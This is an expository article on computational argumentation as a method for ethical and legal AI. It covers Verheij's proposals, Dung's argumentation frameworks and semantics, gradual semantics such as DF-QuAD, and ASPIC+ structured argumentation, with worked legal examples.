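# Computational argumentation and critical thinking as methods for ethical and legal AI

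## What is an argumentation system, and what has it to do with critical thinking?

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can build arguments for and against a claim, compare them and decide which to accept. It draws on logic, philosophy and the study of debate. Much of it comes from researchers in AI and law, who need programs that can handle conflicting testimony and rules with exceptions. Many of them now propose it as a way to build ethical and legal AI, and a single system can be both. "Ethical AI" here means systems whose conduct must respect moral or legal norms, such as a care robot that must protect a patient's confidentiality. "Legal AI" means systems that reason about the law itself, for example about what a statute requires or who owes damages to whom.

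### A witness and an alibi

Verheij (2018) explains the basic idea with a small criminal case in *Arguments for good artificial intelligence*, his inaugural lecture at the University of Groningen. A witness testifies that the suspect was somewhere else during the crime. The testimony is a reason to think that the suspect has an alibi, and the alibi is a reason to think he is innocent. If the court knows nothing else, it can believe he is innocent. The court then learns that the witness is the suspect's partner, which is a reason to suspect a lie and so not to believe the witness about the alibi.

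The chain from testimony to innocence is an argument, which is a set of premises that support a conclusion. The point about the partner is a counterargument, an argument directed at another argument. It removes the support for innocence without proving guilt, since partners sometimes tell the truth and the suspect may really have been elsewhere. The court's first conclusion was reasonable given what it knew, and the court withdrew it after learning more.

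Classical deduction is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. Van Eemeren and Verheij's *Argumentation Theory in Formal and Computational Perspective* gives the example of a traveller called Edith who goes to Vienna or Rome, and who does not go to Rome. It follows that she goes to Vienna, whatever else one learns about her. In symbols, if a set of premises Γ entails a conclusion φ, then Γ together with any further premises Δ still entails φ.

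When a witness testifies to a suspect's alibi, people accept the testimony by default. They withdraw the conclusion that the suspect has an alibi if they learn of an exception, for example that the witness is the suspect's partner, took a bribe or mixed up the dates. Such an inference is defeasible, meaning that it holds unless further information defeats it. In classical logic, one could try to write the exceptions into the rule that such testimony establishes an alibi, but the list has no natural end, and nobody could apply the rule before ruling out every exception on it.

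### Critical thinking, step by step

The court is doing something close to what teachers call critical thinking. It asks what a claim rests on, looks for objections and considers other explanations. Philosophers of education dispute the exact definition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* treats the rival definitions as versions of one concept, "careful thinking directed to a goal". John Dewey, whom many credit with introducing the idea to education, preferred the term "reflective thinking". In a passage from *How We Think*, quoted in the University of Hong Kong's *Defining critical thinking*, he describes it as deliberately seeking the ground of a belief and examining whether that ground is adequate to support it.

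Educators had to divide critical thinking into parts before they could test it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Critical Thinking*, the evaluation staff of the Eight-Year Study, an American experiment in schooling, distinguished five overlapping aspects in 1942, including the ability to interpret data and an understanding of the nature of proof. Later textbooks offered tests for single arguments. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, two founders of informal logic, ask whether an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The partner's testimony is still relevant to where the suspect was, but it is no longer sufficient.

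A programmer has to turn each step into a data structure or a procedure. *Toward Artificial Argumentation* (Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) sorts this work into layers. The program represents a reason as an argument, which in one common format is a pair (Φ, α), where Φ is a set of formulas from the program's knowledge base and α is a claim that those formulas entail. If the knowledge base contains defeasible rules, the argument is usually a tree with the claim at the root and the premises at the leaves. The program represents an objection by recording that one argument attacks another, and it reaches a conclusion by computing which arguments survive the attacks together. If several parties take part, a protocol determines the allowed moves. For example, it may admit a new argument only if it attacks an earlier one. A rhetorical layer, which some systems leave out, adapts the arguments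 to an audience.

In the alibi example, the program will stop concluding that the suspect is innocent only if it has the fact that the witness is his partner, a rule that a partner might lie, and a rule that a lie cancels the support for the alibi. A juror would supply these without being asked. But readers can inspect every step of the program's reasoning and point to the one that fails. According to the Stanford entry, critical thinkers also have dispositions as well as abilities, meaning that they think critically when the occasion calls for it. The nearest equivalent in a program is an instruction to search for counterarguments before it answers, and that search is limited to the knowledge the program contains.

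Verheij defines an argumentation system as one that can conduct a critical discussion, in which it constructs, tests and evaluates hypotheses on the basis of reasonable arguments. In a criminal case, for example, the hypotheses could be that the suspect is guilty or that he is innocent. A website that collects the pros and cons of banning violent video games would not qualify, because it doesn't evaluate them. Van Eemeren and Verheij explain that "critical discussion" is also a technical term in the study of argument for an ideal exchange in which the parties establish that they disagree, settle their starting points, argue, and then determine the result. Verheij's definition doesn't specify what makes an argument "reasonable", and most of the formal work in the field is an attempt to specify this.

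### From Toulmin to the computational turn

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin introduced the best-known diagram of argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He rejected the view that the formal logic of his time could deal with argument in general. His model has six parts, which the alibi illustrates. The claim is that the suspect was elsewhere, and the data are the witness's words. The warrant, that people who testify to what they saw are generally reliable, justifies the step from the data to the claim. The backing supports the warrant, perhaps with the experience of courts with sworn witnesses. A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how firmly the claim holds, and a condition of rebuttal states an exception, here that the witness has a motive to lie.

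Toulmin held that these steps are the same in every field but that the backing varies, so a warrant in medicine needs a different kind of support from a warrant in law. He took courts as his model and acknowledged a debt to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In a 1948 paper, quoted in *Argumentation and Artificial Intelligence* (van Eemeren et al., 2014), Hart had observed that a defendant can answer an accusation either by denying the facts or by admitting them and pleading that other circumstances bring the case under a recognised exception.

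Researchers in AI met the same problem from another side. They wanted programs to conclude that a bird can fly and to take the conclusion back on learning that the bird is a penguin. In 1980 Raymond Reiter proposed a logic of default rules for the purpose. His first example reads:

BIRD(x) : M FLY(x) / FLY(x)

Here M stands for "it is consistent to assume". If x is a bird, and nothing in the program's knowledge contradicts the assumption that x flies, the program may conclude that x flies. Once the program has the information that x is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, the assumption is no longer consistent and the rule does not apply. Logics of this kind are non-monotonic.

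The philosopher John Pollock brought the two lines together in 1987 by pointing out that "defeasible reasoning" in philosophy was roughly what AI called non-monotonic reasoning. He defined P as a prima facie reason for Q if P is a reason to believe Q, but P together with some circumstance R is not. R is then a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason for the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting defeater breaks the link between reason and conclusion without counting against the conclusion. In Pollock's example of an undercutting defeater, an object looks red under a red lamp. It may well be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so. The discovery about the partner is also an undercutting defeater, whereas camera footage of the suspect at the scene would be a rebutting one. The distinction matters in practice because, after an undercutting defeater, independent evidence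 can still establish the conclusion without having to outweigh a reason against it.

Pollock also believed that a good theory of reasoning should run as a program, whose failures would serve as counterexamples to the theory. Some others in the field were less interested in such tests. In 1994, Matthew Ginsberg complained that research on non-monotonic logic had come to focus on toy examples and mathematics, until hardly anyone outside a small circle could judge its value. Research on argument supplied the field with new material from courts and everyday disputes. From the 1990s on, argumentation theorists and computer scientists increasingly worked together, helped by a 1995 paper in which Phan Minh Dung reduced a debate to a network of arguments and the attacks between them.

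### Knowledge systems and data systems

Verheij wants argumentation systems because of a split within AI. In what he calls a knowledge system, people enter the relevant knowledge directly and the program reasons with it. He takes an example from Dutch tort law, the law on compensation for harm:

damages ∧ unlawful ∧ imputable ∧ causal connection ⇒ duty to repair

Someone who has to pay for a broken phone can ask such a program why, and it can list the four conditions. If they think their act was lawful, they know which condition to dispute. A data system instead learns from examples. For instance, training on many shapes of the capital A adjusts a neural network's internal structure until it recognises the letter, without anyone writing a rule for what an A is.

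Verheij argues that good AI gives good answers, supports them with good reasons and makes good choices, and that the data systems of 2017 fell short on all three. Google recorded his train journey back from Amsterdam to Groningen, about 190 kilometres in two hours, as a bicycle trip. He could not tell the system that people do not cycle that far in that time. He also could not ask it for a reason, and it had chosen cycling only because the trip looked slightly more like the cycling trips in its data than the train trips. His example of bad choices was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with users and became so offensive that the company took it offline after 16 hours.

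A system can score well and still decide for the wrong reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence as Law*, Verheij (2020) imagines a machine with one button that pronounces every defendant guilty. According to Dutch conviction statistics, it would be right in 91 cases out of 100, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how to decide on guilt. He also describes a 1993 experiment by Trevor Bench-Capon, which is better evidence because the correct rule was known in advance. Bench-Capon trained a neural network on invented applications for a welfare benefit that women could receive from the age of 60 and men from 65. The network scored well overall, but it had learned a gap of about 15 years between the sexes instead of 5, and age began to count long before 60. The overall score did not reveal these errors, which could have led to wrong decisions for some applicants. When he trained the network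 on cases that failed only a single condition, the gap came out at 5 years, though age still counted too early.

According to Verheij, knowledge systems also have weaknesses, since they do not learn from data, are hard to scale, and handle images badly. He therefore proposes argumentation systems to combine the strengths of knowledge systems and data systems. Such a system would answer a "why" question with reasons for and against, follow norms while attending to circumstances, and use data to evaluate new hypotheses. His diagram of the field's history shows the two branches meeting around 2025.

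Part of this contrast is out of date. Present-day language models are data systems, yet they will give a reason when asked and usually stop insulting people when told to. Verheij's objection still holds in a narrower form, because the reason a model gives may not be what produced its answer. His proposal rested on a formal result, that sixteen ranked cases are enough to make a whole structure of tort rules and exceptions valid. He called it no big step from there to treating cases as data for learning. That seems optimistic, because his cases are already described in the statute's terms ("unlawful", "imputable"). Real files contain letters, photographs and contradictory statements, and a person or program must first decide from these whether what happened was unlawful.

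### AI as law

Lawyers know this difficulty well, and it is central to *Artificial Intelligence as Law*, which began as Verheij's presidential address to the 2019 conference on AI and law in Montreal. Verheij gives the example of a sign on a tower that read "The Netherlands disarm". The sign arguably broke a landscape regulation of the province of North Holland, but in 1967 the Dutch Supreme Court found no offence, because the regulation conflicted with the freedom of speech in the constitution and so was not binding.

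A program that only applied the regulation to the facts would have convicted. Verheij calls this view of law the subsumption model, in which applying rules to facts produces a conclusion. The court also had to decide that a sign on a tower counts as speech, which no rule settled, and that the constitution prevailed over the provincial regulation. Verheij describes such work as theory construction. The judges start with a provisional view of the facts, the rules and the outcome, and revise all three in discussion until they have a position that has withstood criticism.

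He then recommends the same procedure for AI in general. Researchers have treated AI as mathematics, technology, psychology and sociology, a list he adapts from Toulmin's remarks on logic. He adds AI as law, which would produce "hybrid critical discussion systems" that construct and evaluate different hypothetical perspectives until they find a good answer. "Hybrid" means that they combine explicit knowledge with machine learning. His ambition is the same as in the 2017 lecture, but he now uses a new name because "argumentation" might strike his audience as too narrow.

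The analogy has limits. Courts work well partly because opposing parties have a strong incentive to find the weak points in each other's case, and because a judge has the authority to end the argument. A program that copies the form of a legal discussion does not thereby gain that incentive or authority. Law can also be unjust. Verheij counts justice among the aims of law, alongside the principle that rules bind the government too, but a system could faithfully follow a bad statute and argue without error for the result. Ethical AI therefore has to allow argument about the norms themselves as well as about how they are applied.

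More recently, Verheij has described his subject as "hybrid argumentation", which now combines people and machines. He asks whether each can strengthen the other's arguments. In the alibi case, the division of labour would be modest. The program would keep track of what depends on the testimony, and a person would point out that the witness lives with the suspect.

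## How does a program decide which of several conflicting arguments to accept?

A court can see at once that the discovery about the partner cancels the alibi. A program needs a general procedure, because the attacks between arguments in a larger dispute are too complex to follow by eye. Most later work builds on the procedure that Dung (1995) proposed in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Yu, van der Torre and Markovich, in *Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation*, call it a paradigm shift and organise the field's open problems around it.

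Dung begins with the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, and with a quarrel between a man and a woman whose countries are at war. The man says his government cannot negotiate with hers because hers does not recognise his. The woman replies that his government does not recognise hers either. At this point neither has won. The man then adds that her government is a terrorist government, which would justify his government in refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, he has won.

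### Arguments and attacks

Dung ignores the content of the arguments and keeps only the conflicts between them. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs from AR. The pair (A, B) means that A attacks B. In the quarrel, AR contains the first speaker's two arguments, i₁ and i₂, and the second speaker's argument a. The attacks are (i₁, a), (a, i₁) and (i₂, a). One can draw any framework with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack. A person or another part of the program must first build the arguments and find the attacks.

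A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S. S defends an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some argument in S attacks B. S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members. In the quarrel, {i₁} is admissible because i₁ attacks its only attacker. The set {a} is not admissible because i₂ attacks a and nothing in the set attacks i₂.

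An admissible set is a position that someone could hold without contradiction and with an answer to every objection in the framework. There are usually several, and the empty set is always one of them. A semantics is a rule that picks out the sets a reasoner may accept, which Dung calls extensions. He defined four kinds:

- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
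- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one, and it is a subset of all the other complete extensions.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is as large as possible, meaning that no larger admissible set contains it. Every framework has at least one.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. A framework may have none.

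Every stable extension is also preferred, and every preferred extension is complete. In the quarrel all four definitions give the same answer, {i₁, i₂}.

Dung showed that several existing theories, including Reiter's logic of default rules and Pollock's theory of defeaters, are special cases of this scheme. They build arguments differently but use the same method to determine which arguments survive attack. Dung's framework is influential mainly because results about it apply to all of these theories.

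### Labelling the alibi

The easiest way to compute the grounded extension is to label the arguments one at a time. Take the alibi case and add a third argument in favour of the witness:

- T: The witness testifies that the suspect was elsewhere, so he has an alibi.
- P: The witness is the suspect's partner, so the testimony may be a lie and does not establish the alibi.
- N: The witness made the statement before hearing of any crime, so there was no reason to lie.

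P attacks T, and N attacks P. The program labels an argument "in" if all its attackers are out, which includes the case where it has no attackers. It labels an argument "out" if at least one attacker is in. It repeats these two rules until nothing changes, and labels whatever remains "undecided". Here it needs three steps:

1. N has no attackers, so N is in.
2. N attacks P and N is in, so P is out.
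3. The only attacker of T is P, and P is out, so T is in.

The grounded extension is {N, T}, so the court can again accept the alibi. Before N was added, P had no attackers, so P was in and T was out. Researchers say that N reinstates T by defeating its attacker, even though N contains no evidence about where the suspect was. If phone records now show that the partner already knew about the crime, they provide a fourth argument, which attacks N. Then N is out, P is in and T is out again.

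The procedure restores T completely, as if nobody had raised a doubt. Experiments can test whether people do the same. The procedure also ignores the content of an attack. If a careless user enters "the witness has red hair" as an attack on T, the program will reject the alibi until somebody attacks that remark.

Martin Caminada proved in 2006 that the complete extensions, which include the grounded extension, correspond exactly to the labellings in which an argument is "in" if and only if all its attackers are "out", and "out" if and only if at least one attacker is "in". A person can therefore check a program's answer one argument at a time, without knowing how the program found it.

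### Arguments that attack each other

The alibi example has only one solution because the attacks run in one direction. Suppose instead that a neighbour testifies that the suspect was at home at nine, and a shopkeeper testifies that he was in her shop then. Call these arguments H and S. They attack each other, since he cannot have been in both places. Both have an attacker, so the labelling procedure never starts, both remain undecided, and the grounded extension is empty.

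There are two preferred extensions, {H} and {S}. The set {H} is admissible because H attacks its attacker, and it cannot grow because adding S would create a conflict. The same holds for {S}. Both extensions are also stable. The standard example of this structure is the "Nixon diamond". Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which is a reason to think he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a reason to think he was not.

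A further argument can settle such a conflict. Atkinson and colleagues give the example of a patient with high blood pressure. One argument recommends diuretics and another recommends beta blockers, and each attacks the other because a doctor would give only one of them. A third argument is that beta blockers are unsafe for this patient, who has emphysema. Nothing attacks this third argument, so it is in, the argument for beta blockers is out, and the argument for diuretics is in. The quarrel between the two countries has the same structure, with the charge of terrorism in place of the emphysema. But the charge settles the quarrel only because nobody has answered it. If the second speaker makes the same charge against the first government, and the two charges attack each other, the grounded extension becomes empty.

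When three arguments attack each other in a cycle, none of them can consistently be accepted. Suppose witness X testifies that witness Y is a habitual liar, Y says the same of Z, and Z says the same of X. Each accusation is a reason to disregard the next witness, so X attacks Y, Y attacks Z and Z attacks X. If X is in, then Y is out, so Z is in, so X is out, which is a contradiction. Starting with Y or Z also leads to a contradiction.

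This framework has no stable extension, because no conflict-free set attacks every argument outside it. Any two of the three arguments conflict, so a conflict-free set contains at most one of them. The set {X} attacks Y but not Z, and the empty set attacks nothing. {X} is also not admissible, because Z attacks X and {X} does not attack Z. The same reasoning applies to {Y} and {Z}, since the three arguments attack each other in a cycle. The empty set is therefore the only admissible set, which makes it the grounded extension and the only preferred extension.

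| Framework | Grounded | Complete | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibi: N attacks P, P attacks T | {N, T} | {N, T} | {N, T} | {N, T} |
| Two witnesses who contradict each other | empty set | empty set, {H}, {S} | {H}, {S} | {H}, {S} |
| Three witnesses who accuse each other in a circle | empty set | empty set | empty set | none exists |

Dung used a version of the problem of pairing people in stable marriages to show that a framework with no stable extension can still describe a sensible situation. Some researchers had believed that such a knowledge base must contain a mistake. Three witnesses can also accuse each other in a circle without the police having made any error in recording their statements. Yet if one file contains both this circle and the alibi example, the whole file has no stable extension, even though the accusations have nothing to do with the alibi. The preferred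 extension is still {N, T}. This is a good reason to avoid stable semantics in a system that has to keep working when part of its information is muddled.

### Credulous and sceptical acceptance

When a framework has several extensions, a program still has to decide whether to accept a given argument. ICCMA, an international competition for argumentation software, uses the two standard definitions. An argument is credulously accepted under a semantics if it belongs to at least one extension, and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. Under preferred semantics, the neighbour's testimony and the shopkeeper's testimony are each credulously but not sceptically accepted.

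*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a 25th-anniversary article revisiting Dung's work of the same title, gives an example from an online debate about vaccination. Argument A is that vaccination programmes save many lives. Argument B is that they should stop because independent sources report serious side effects. Argument C is that, according to major medical organisations, those sources lack scientific evidence, and argument D is that the organisations have conflicts of interest. A and B attack each other, C and D attack each other, and C attacks B. The preferred extensions are {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}, so all four arguments are credulously accepted and none is sceptically accepted. A health ministry can learn very little from this result because the input gives an unsupported charge of bias the same force as a body of evidence.

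Sceptical acceptance comes in more than one kind, so a cautious system still has to choose between them. Suppose an eyewitness says she recognised the suspect at the scene at midnight. One barman testifies that she spent the whole evening drinking in his bar, and a second barman testifies that she spent it drinking in his. Their statements attack each other, and each also attacks the identification, since either way she was drunk. The identification in turn attacks the argument that the police should release the suspect because nothing places him at the scene.

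There are two preferred extensions, one with the first barman's statement and one with the second's. Both contain the argument for release, so it is sceptically accepted. The grounded extension is empty because every argument here has an attacker, so the procedure for building it cannot start. Dung notes that the arguments shared by all preferred extensions can differ from the grounded extension, and in this example the man's release depends on which is used. Preferred semantics seems right if one of the barmen must be telling the truth, while grounded semantics seems right if the contradiction suggests that both are making it up.

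A program may also need different acceptance rules for different conclusions. Suppose that one medical record shows a penicillin allergy and another shows that there is none, so neither conclusion is sceptically accepted. If the program prescribes penicillin only when its safety is sceptically accepted, it will not prescribe it, which is the cautious choice. But if it warns the doctor only when the allergy is sceptically accepted, it will give no warning of a possible allergy, so credulous acceptance is the safer rule for warnings. Designers have to choose the rule for each action according to which mistake would do more harm.

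Under stable semantics, if there are no stable extensions, every argument trivially belongs to all of them, so by the usual convention each one is sceptically accepted. In the file with the three conflicting witnesses, a program that follows this convention will accept both the testimony and the argument that the testimony may be a lie. The program must therefore first check that a stable extension exists.

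### How long the computation takes

The grounded extension takes little computation to find. Each round of the labelling procedure settles at least one argument, so a framework with n arguments needs at most n rounds. Finding the extension takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The other semantics can require a search through many sets. Thirty separate pairs of witnesses who contradict each other make a framework of only 60 arguments, but it has 2³⁰ preferred extensions, more than a billion, because one can choose a side in each pair independently. Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, collect the exact results:

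| Question | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument in at least one extension? | polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is the argument in every extension? | polynomial time | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics is in NP because, given an admissible set that contains the argument, the computer only has to check the set for conflicts and missing defences. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest of those in which a computer can check a "no" answer in polynomial time.

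Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is harder still. Showing that an argument is not in every preferred extension requires finding a preferred extension that omits it. But checking that a set is preferred means ruling out any larger admissible set that contains it, which is also a hard search. This search within a search places the problem in Π₂ᵖ, a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP.

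These results concern the worst case, and actual programs do much better. *ICCMA 2025* (Wallner, 2026) gives the final results of the latest competition, announced in February 2026. The competition used 322 frameworks with at least 100 arguments each, and limited solvers to 20 minutes and 32 gigabytes of memory per question (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*). A solver's score is its average running time in seconds, counting each question on which it reached a limit as 2,400 seconds.

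According to ICCMA's *Results and Data*, the solver mu-toksia came first in the hardest of these tasks, sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics, with an average time of 127 seconds. Each failure counts as 2,400 seconds in that average, so mu-toksia failed on at most 17 of the 322 frameworks. Its average for credulous acceptance was 88 seconds, so it failed on at most 11. Many of the leading solvers translate the question into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make the formula true. A separate track is for faster programs that may give wrong answers. The best of them correctly answered 306 of the 322 questions about sceptical acceptance, with a one-minute limit for each.

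Programs generated most of the test frameworks, so the results may not carry over to frameworks from real disputes. But many legal and ethical disputes are small. A dispute with 12 arguments has only 4,096 sets of arguments, which a laptop can check in a moment. In the competition's main track, a solver that accepts an argument credulously must also produce a set of arguments that proves its answer. This rule matters more than speed for legal and ethical uses, because a lawyer could read the set and look for weak points.

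### Arguments with degrees of strength

Dung's framework cannot express that one doubt is slight and another serious. Gradual semantics gives each argument a number instead of a label. Many versions let one argument support another as well as attack it, which suits disputes where several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion.

One of the best known is DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago, Francesca Toni and colleagues introduced in 2016. The letters stand for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". In an earlier version, adding a supporter of almost no strength could make the result jump, and DF-QuAD removes the jump. Each argument starts with a base score w between 0 and 1, which represents how strong it is before anyone considers the other arguments. The program first combines the strengths of an argument's attackers, a₁ to aₙ, into one number:

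att = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

It combines the supporters in the same way into a number called sup. If there are no attackers or no supporters, the corresponding number is 0. The final strength of the argument is then:

w − w × (att − sup), if att is at least as large as sup

w + (1 − w) × (sup − att), if sup is larger

The score moves from w towards 0 if the attackers are stronger, and towards 1 if the supporters are stronger. How far it moves depends on the difference in strength between the two groups.

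In the alibi case, the claim that the suspect was elsewhere starts with an invented score of 0.5. The testimony and a bus ticket support the claim, and a phone signal near the scene attacks it. The partner argument attacks the testimony, and the early statement attacks the partner argument.

| Argument | Base score | Calculation | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early statement (N) | 0.5 | nothing attacks or supports it | 0.5 |
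| Witness is the partner (P) | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Testimony | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.56 |
| Bus ticket | 0.5 | nothing attacks or supports it | 0.5 |
| Phone signal | 0.4 | nothing attacks or supports it | 0.4 |
| Suspect was elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.78 − 0.4) | 0.69 |

The 0.78 in the last row is the combined support, 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.5). Without the early statement, the partner argument would keep its full 0.6, the testimony would fall to 0.32 and the claim would end at 0.63. The early statement strengthens the testimony but does not restore it to its original 0.8. This partial recovery is arguably more realistic than the complete reinstatement in Dung's framework.

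The drawback is that somebody has to supply the base scores. If the phone signal starts at 0.6 instead of 0.4, the claim ends at 0.59. A system that accepts claims above 0.6 would no longer accept it, and few people could justify choosing one number over the other. The formula also treats supporters as independent. Two witnesses with a strength of 0.8 each give a combined support of 0.96, even if they agreed on their story beforehand. If attack and support are equal, the claim keeps its base score, so strong evidence on both sides has the same effect as no evidence.

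Mutual attack is also a problem for DF-QuAD, which starts from arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the claim. A cycle may contain no such arguments. Starting from the base scores and updating them repeatedly can fail too. If two arguments with a base score of 1 attack each other, both scores fall to 0 in the first round, return to 1 in the second, and keep alternating.

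### Does the choice of semantics matter in real disputes?

Verheij has a more basic objection to Dung's approach, whose mathematics he calls beautiful but doubts is right for argumentation. He counts six semantics for frameworks in which arguments can only attack one another, two of which he discovered himself, and at least eleven once arguments can also support one another. Yet he observes that in real arguments nobody ever disputes whether the semantics should be grounded, complete, preferred or stable.

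Dung conceded that nobody could prove his theory correct and that he could only offer convincing examples. Apart from a quarrel he invented, his examples were mostly other formal systems, along with problems from game theory and the marriage problem. They show that the framework is general, but they are weak evidence that it describes how people settle disagreements.

Part of the answer to Verheij is that the choice of semantics makes no difference in most simple disputes. If a finite framework has no cycles, the grounded extension is also the only complete, preferred and stable one. In the alibi case, the lawyers' arguments about the partner and the early statement therefore have the same outcome under all four semantics.

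When the choice of semantics matters, people argue about it without using the technical terms. In the case of the two barmen, one detective might say that the eyewitness was drunk whichever barman is right, so the suspect should go free. Her colleague might refuse to rely on either barman until he knows which one is lying. The first detective uses preferred semantics with sceptical acceptance, and the second uses grounded semantics. On this view, the choices reflect different standards of caution. Atkinson and colleagues similarly write that attitudes to belief range from extremely sceptical to extremely credulous, and that different formal methods correspond to these attitudes.

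This reply is convincing for the choice between grounded and preferred semantics, and between credulous and sceptical acceptance. It works less well for stable semantics. When three witnesses accuse each other in a circle, the court accepts none of them under preferred semantics, but stable semantics produces no answer, and no standard of caution corresponds to that. The reply also doesn't cover the standards that courts use. A civil court deciding on the balance of probabilities will ask whether the neighbour or the shopkeeper is more believable. Dung's framework cannot represent that question, and DF-QuAD can settle it only with numbers that someone has already chosen.

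Verheij later looked for different mathematics, based on ranked cases instead of attacks. A designer who stays with Dung's framework should explain the chosen semantics in words that users can dispute, such as "the system accepts a conclusion only if it holds however the conflicts are resolved." Even then, most users will instead want to dispute which arguments and attacks belong in the framework, for example whether the witness really is the suspect's partner, or whether that is a good enough reason to doubt the testimony.

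## How are arguments built from rules and tested with critical questions?

Dung's framework takes a list of arguments and attacks as given, so it cannot stop a user from entering "the witness has red hair" as an attack on her testimony. In structured argumentation, the user would also have to supply a rule that leads from red hair to unreliable testimony, which others could then dispute. One prominent version, ASPIC+, grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) describes it as a framework for specifying systems. A designer chooses the premises and rules, and the definitions of ASPIC+ determine which arguments one can build from them, which arguments attack each other and which attacks succeed. The result is a Dung framework, so a program can evaluate the arguments with any of Dung's semantics.

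### Premises, rules and arguments

The designer divides the premises into axioms, which nobody can attack, and ordinary premises, which people can dispute. Rules are either strict or defeasible. A strict rule, such as "if John was in Holland Park, he was in London", is written with → and has no exceptions. A defeasible rule, such as "if a witness says she saw John in Holland Park, he was there", is written with ⇒ and creates only a presumption.

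The simplest argument is a single premise. If the program has arguments for all the conditions of a rule, it can apply the rule to build a larger argument for the rule's conclusion. Repeating this step produces a tree, and the smaller arguments inside it are its sub-arguments.

One of Modgil and Prakken's examples concerns a professor who snores in a university library. The ordinary premises are that he snores and that he is a professor. There are three defeasible rules:

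- d1: Snores ⇒ Misbehaves
- d2: Misbehaves ⇒ Access denied
- d3: Professor ⇒ Not access denied

The program can build five arguments from this material:

- A1: Snores
- A2: A1 ⇒ Misbehaves
- A3: A2 ⇒ Access denied
- B1: Professor
- B2: B1 ⇒ Not access denied

### Three ways to attack an argument

ASPIC+ applies Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting to defeasible rules. A rebutting argument contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible rule, and an undercutting argument concludes that the rule does not apply. Each defeasible rule can have a name, such as d1, so that "not d1" means the rule does not apply in this case. An argument can also undermine another by contradicting one of its ordinary premises. An attack on a sub-argument is also an attack on every argument that contains it.

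Nobody can attack a strict rule or its conclusion. Someone who accepts that John was in Holland Park has to accept that he was in London, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to attack the premise.

In the library, A3 and B2 rebut each other, and there are no other attacks. If the designer supplies nothing more, the result is the same stalemate as between the neighbour and the shopkeeper.

### From attacks to defeats

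Priorities can resolve a conflict between arguments that attack each other. A rebutting or undermining attack succeeds, and so counts as a defeat, unless the sub-argument under attack is stronger than the attacker. An undercutting attack always succeeds.

Suppose that d2 has the highest priority, d3 comes next and d1 is lowest. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rule in each argument. A3 ends with d2 and B2 ends with d3, so A3 is stronger. A3 therefore defeats B2, and B2 does not defeat A3. The program can now label the arguments as before:

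1. Nothing defeats A1, A2, A3 or B1, so all four are in.
2. A3 defeats B2, so B2 is out.

The program concludes that the library may turn the professor away.

The weakest-link principle compares the weakest elements anywhere in the two arguments. A3 depends on d1, which has a lower priority than d3, and in this example the snoring is also a less certain premise than the professorship. B2 is therefore the stronger argument, so the professor may stay.

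Modgil and Prakken report that some researchers prefer the last-link principle for legal rules. In the snoring example, the conflict is between two rules about access, and d1 only settles what counts as misbehaviour. But they also give a factual example with the same structure. Someone born in Scotland is usually Scottish, and Scottish people usually like whisky, while people who love fitness usually do not. Any doubt about whether the person is Scottish should weaken the conclusion that they like whisky, which favours the weakest-link principle. Most legal cases contain both factual and legal steps. If a designer applies the last-link principle to the whole case, poor evidence of snoring does not weaken the argument for exclusion, and the professor has to attack the evidence directly.

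Even a direct attack can fail if the disputed fact is entered as a bare premise. Suppose video footage suggests that the noise came from another reader, and the designer adds the rule "Footage ⇒ Not snores". Under the last-link principle, an argument without defeasible rules is stronger than any argument that has one, so the premise "Snores" would defeat the argument from the footage, however good the footage is. The designer can avoid this by entering the disputed fact as a defeasible rule without conditions, "⇒ Snores", and giving that rule a priority.

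Suppose the professor snores because of an illness. The designer adds the premise "Ill" (C1) and a rule d4, "Ill ⇒ Not d1", because a symptom is not misconduct. The resulting argument, C2, undercuts A2 and therefore also A3. Nothing attacks C2, so C2 is in, A2 and A3 are out, and B2 is in again. The professor may stay, whichever principle the designer chose. The program still accepts that he snores and withdraws only the conclusions that depended on d1.

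Other formalisms differ in what can be attacked or in how they reach a verdict. In assumption-based argumentation, all rules are deductive and every attack targets an assumption, so a designer must express exceptions and priorities as extra assumptions and rules. Like ASPIC+, defeasible logic programming has strict and defeasible rules, but its designers restricted the language to make computation easier and did not intend it to produce Dung frameworks.

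### Conclusions that fit together

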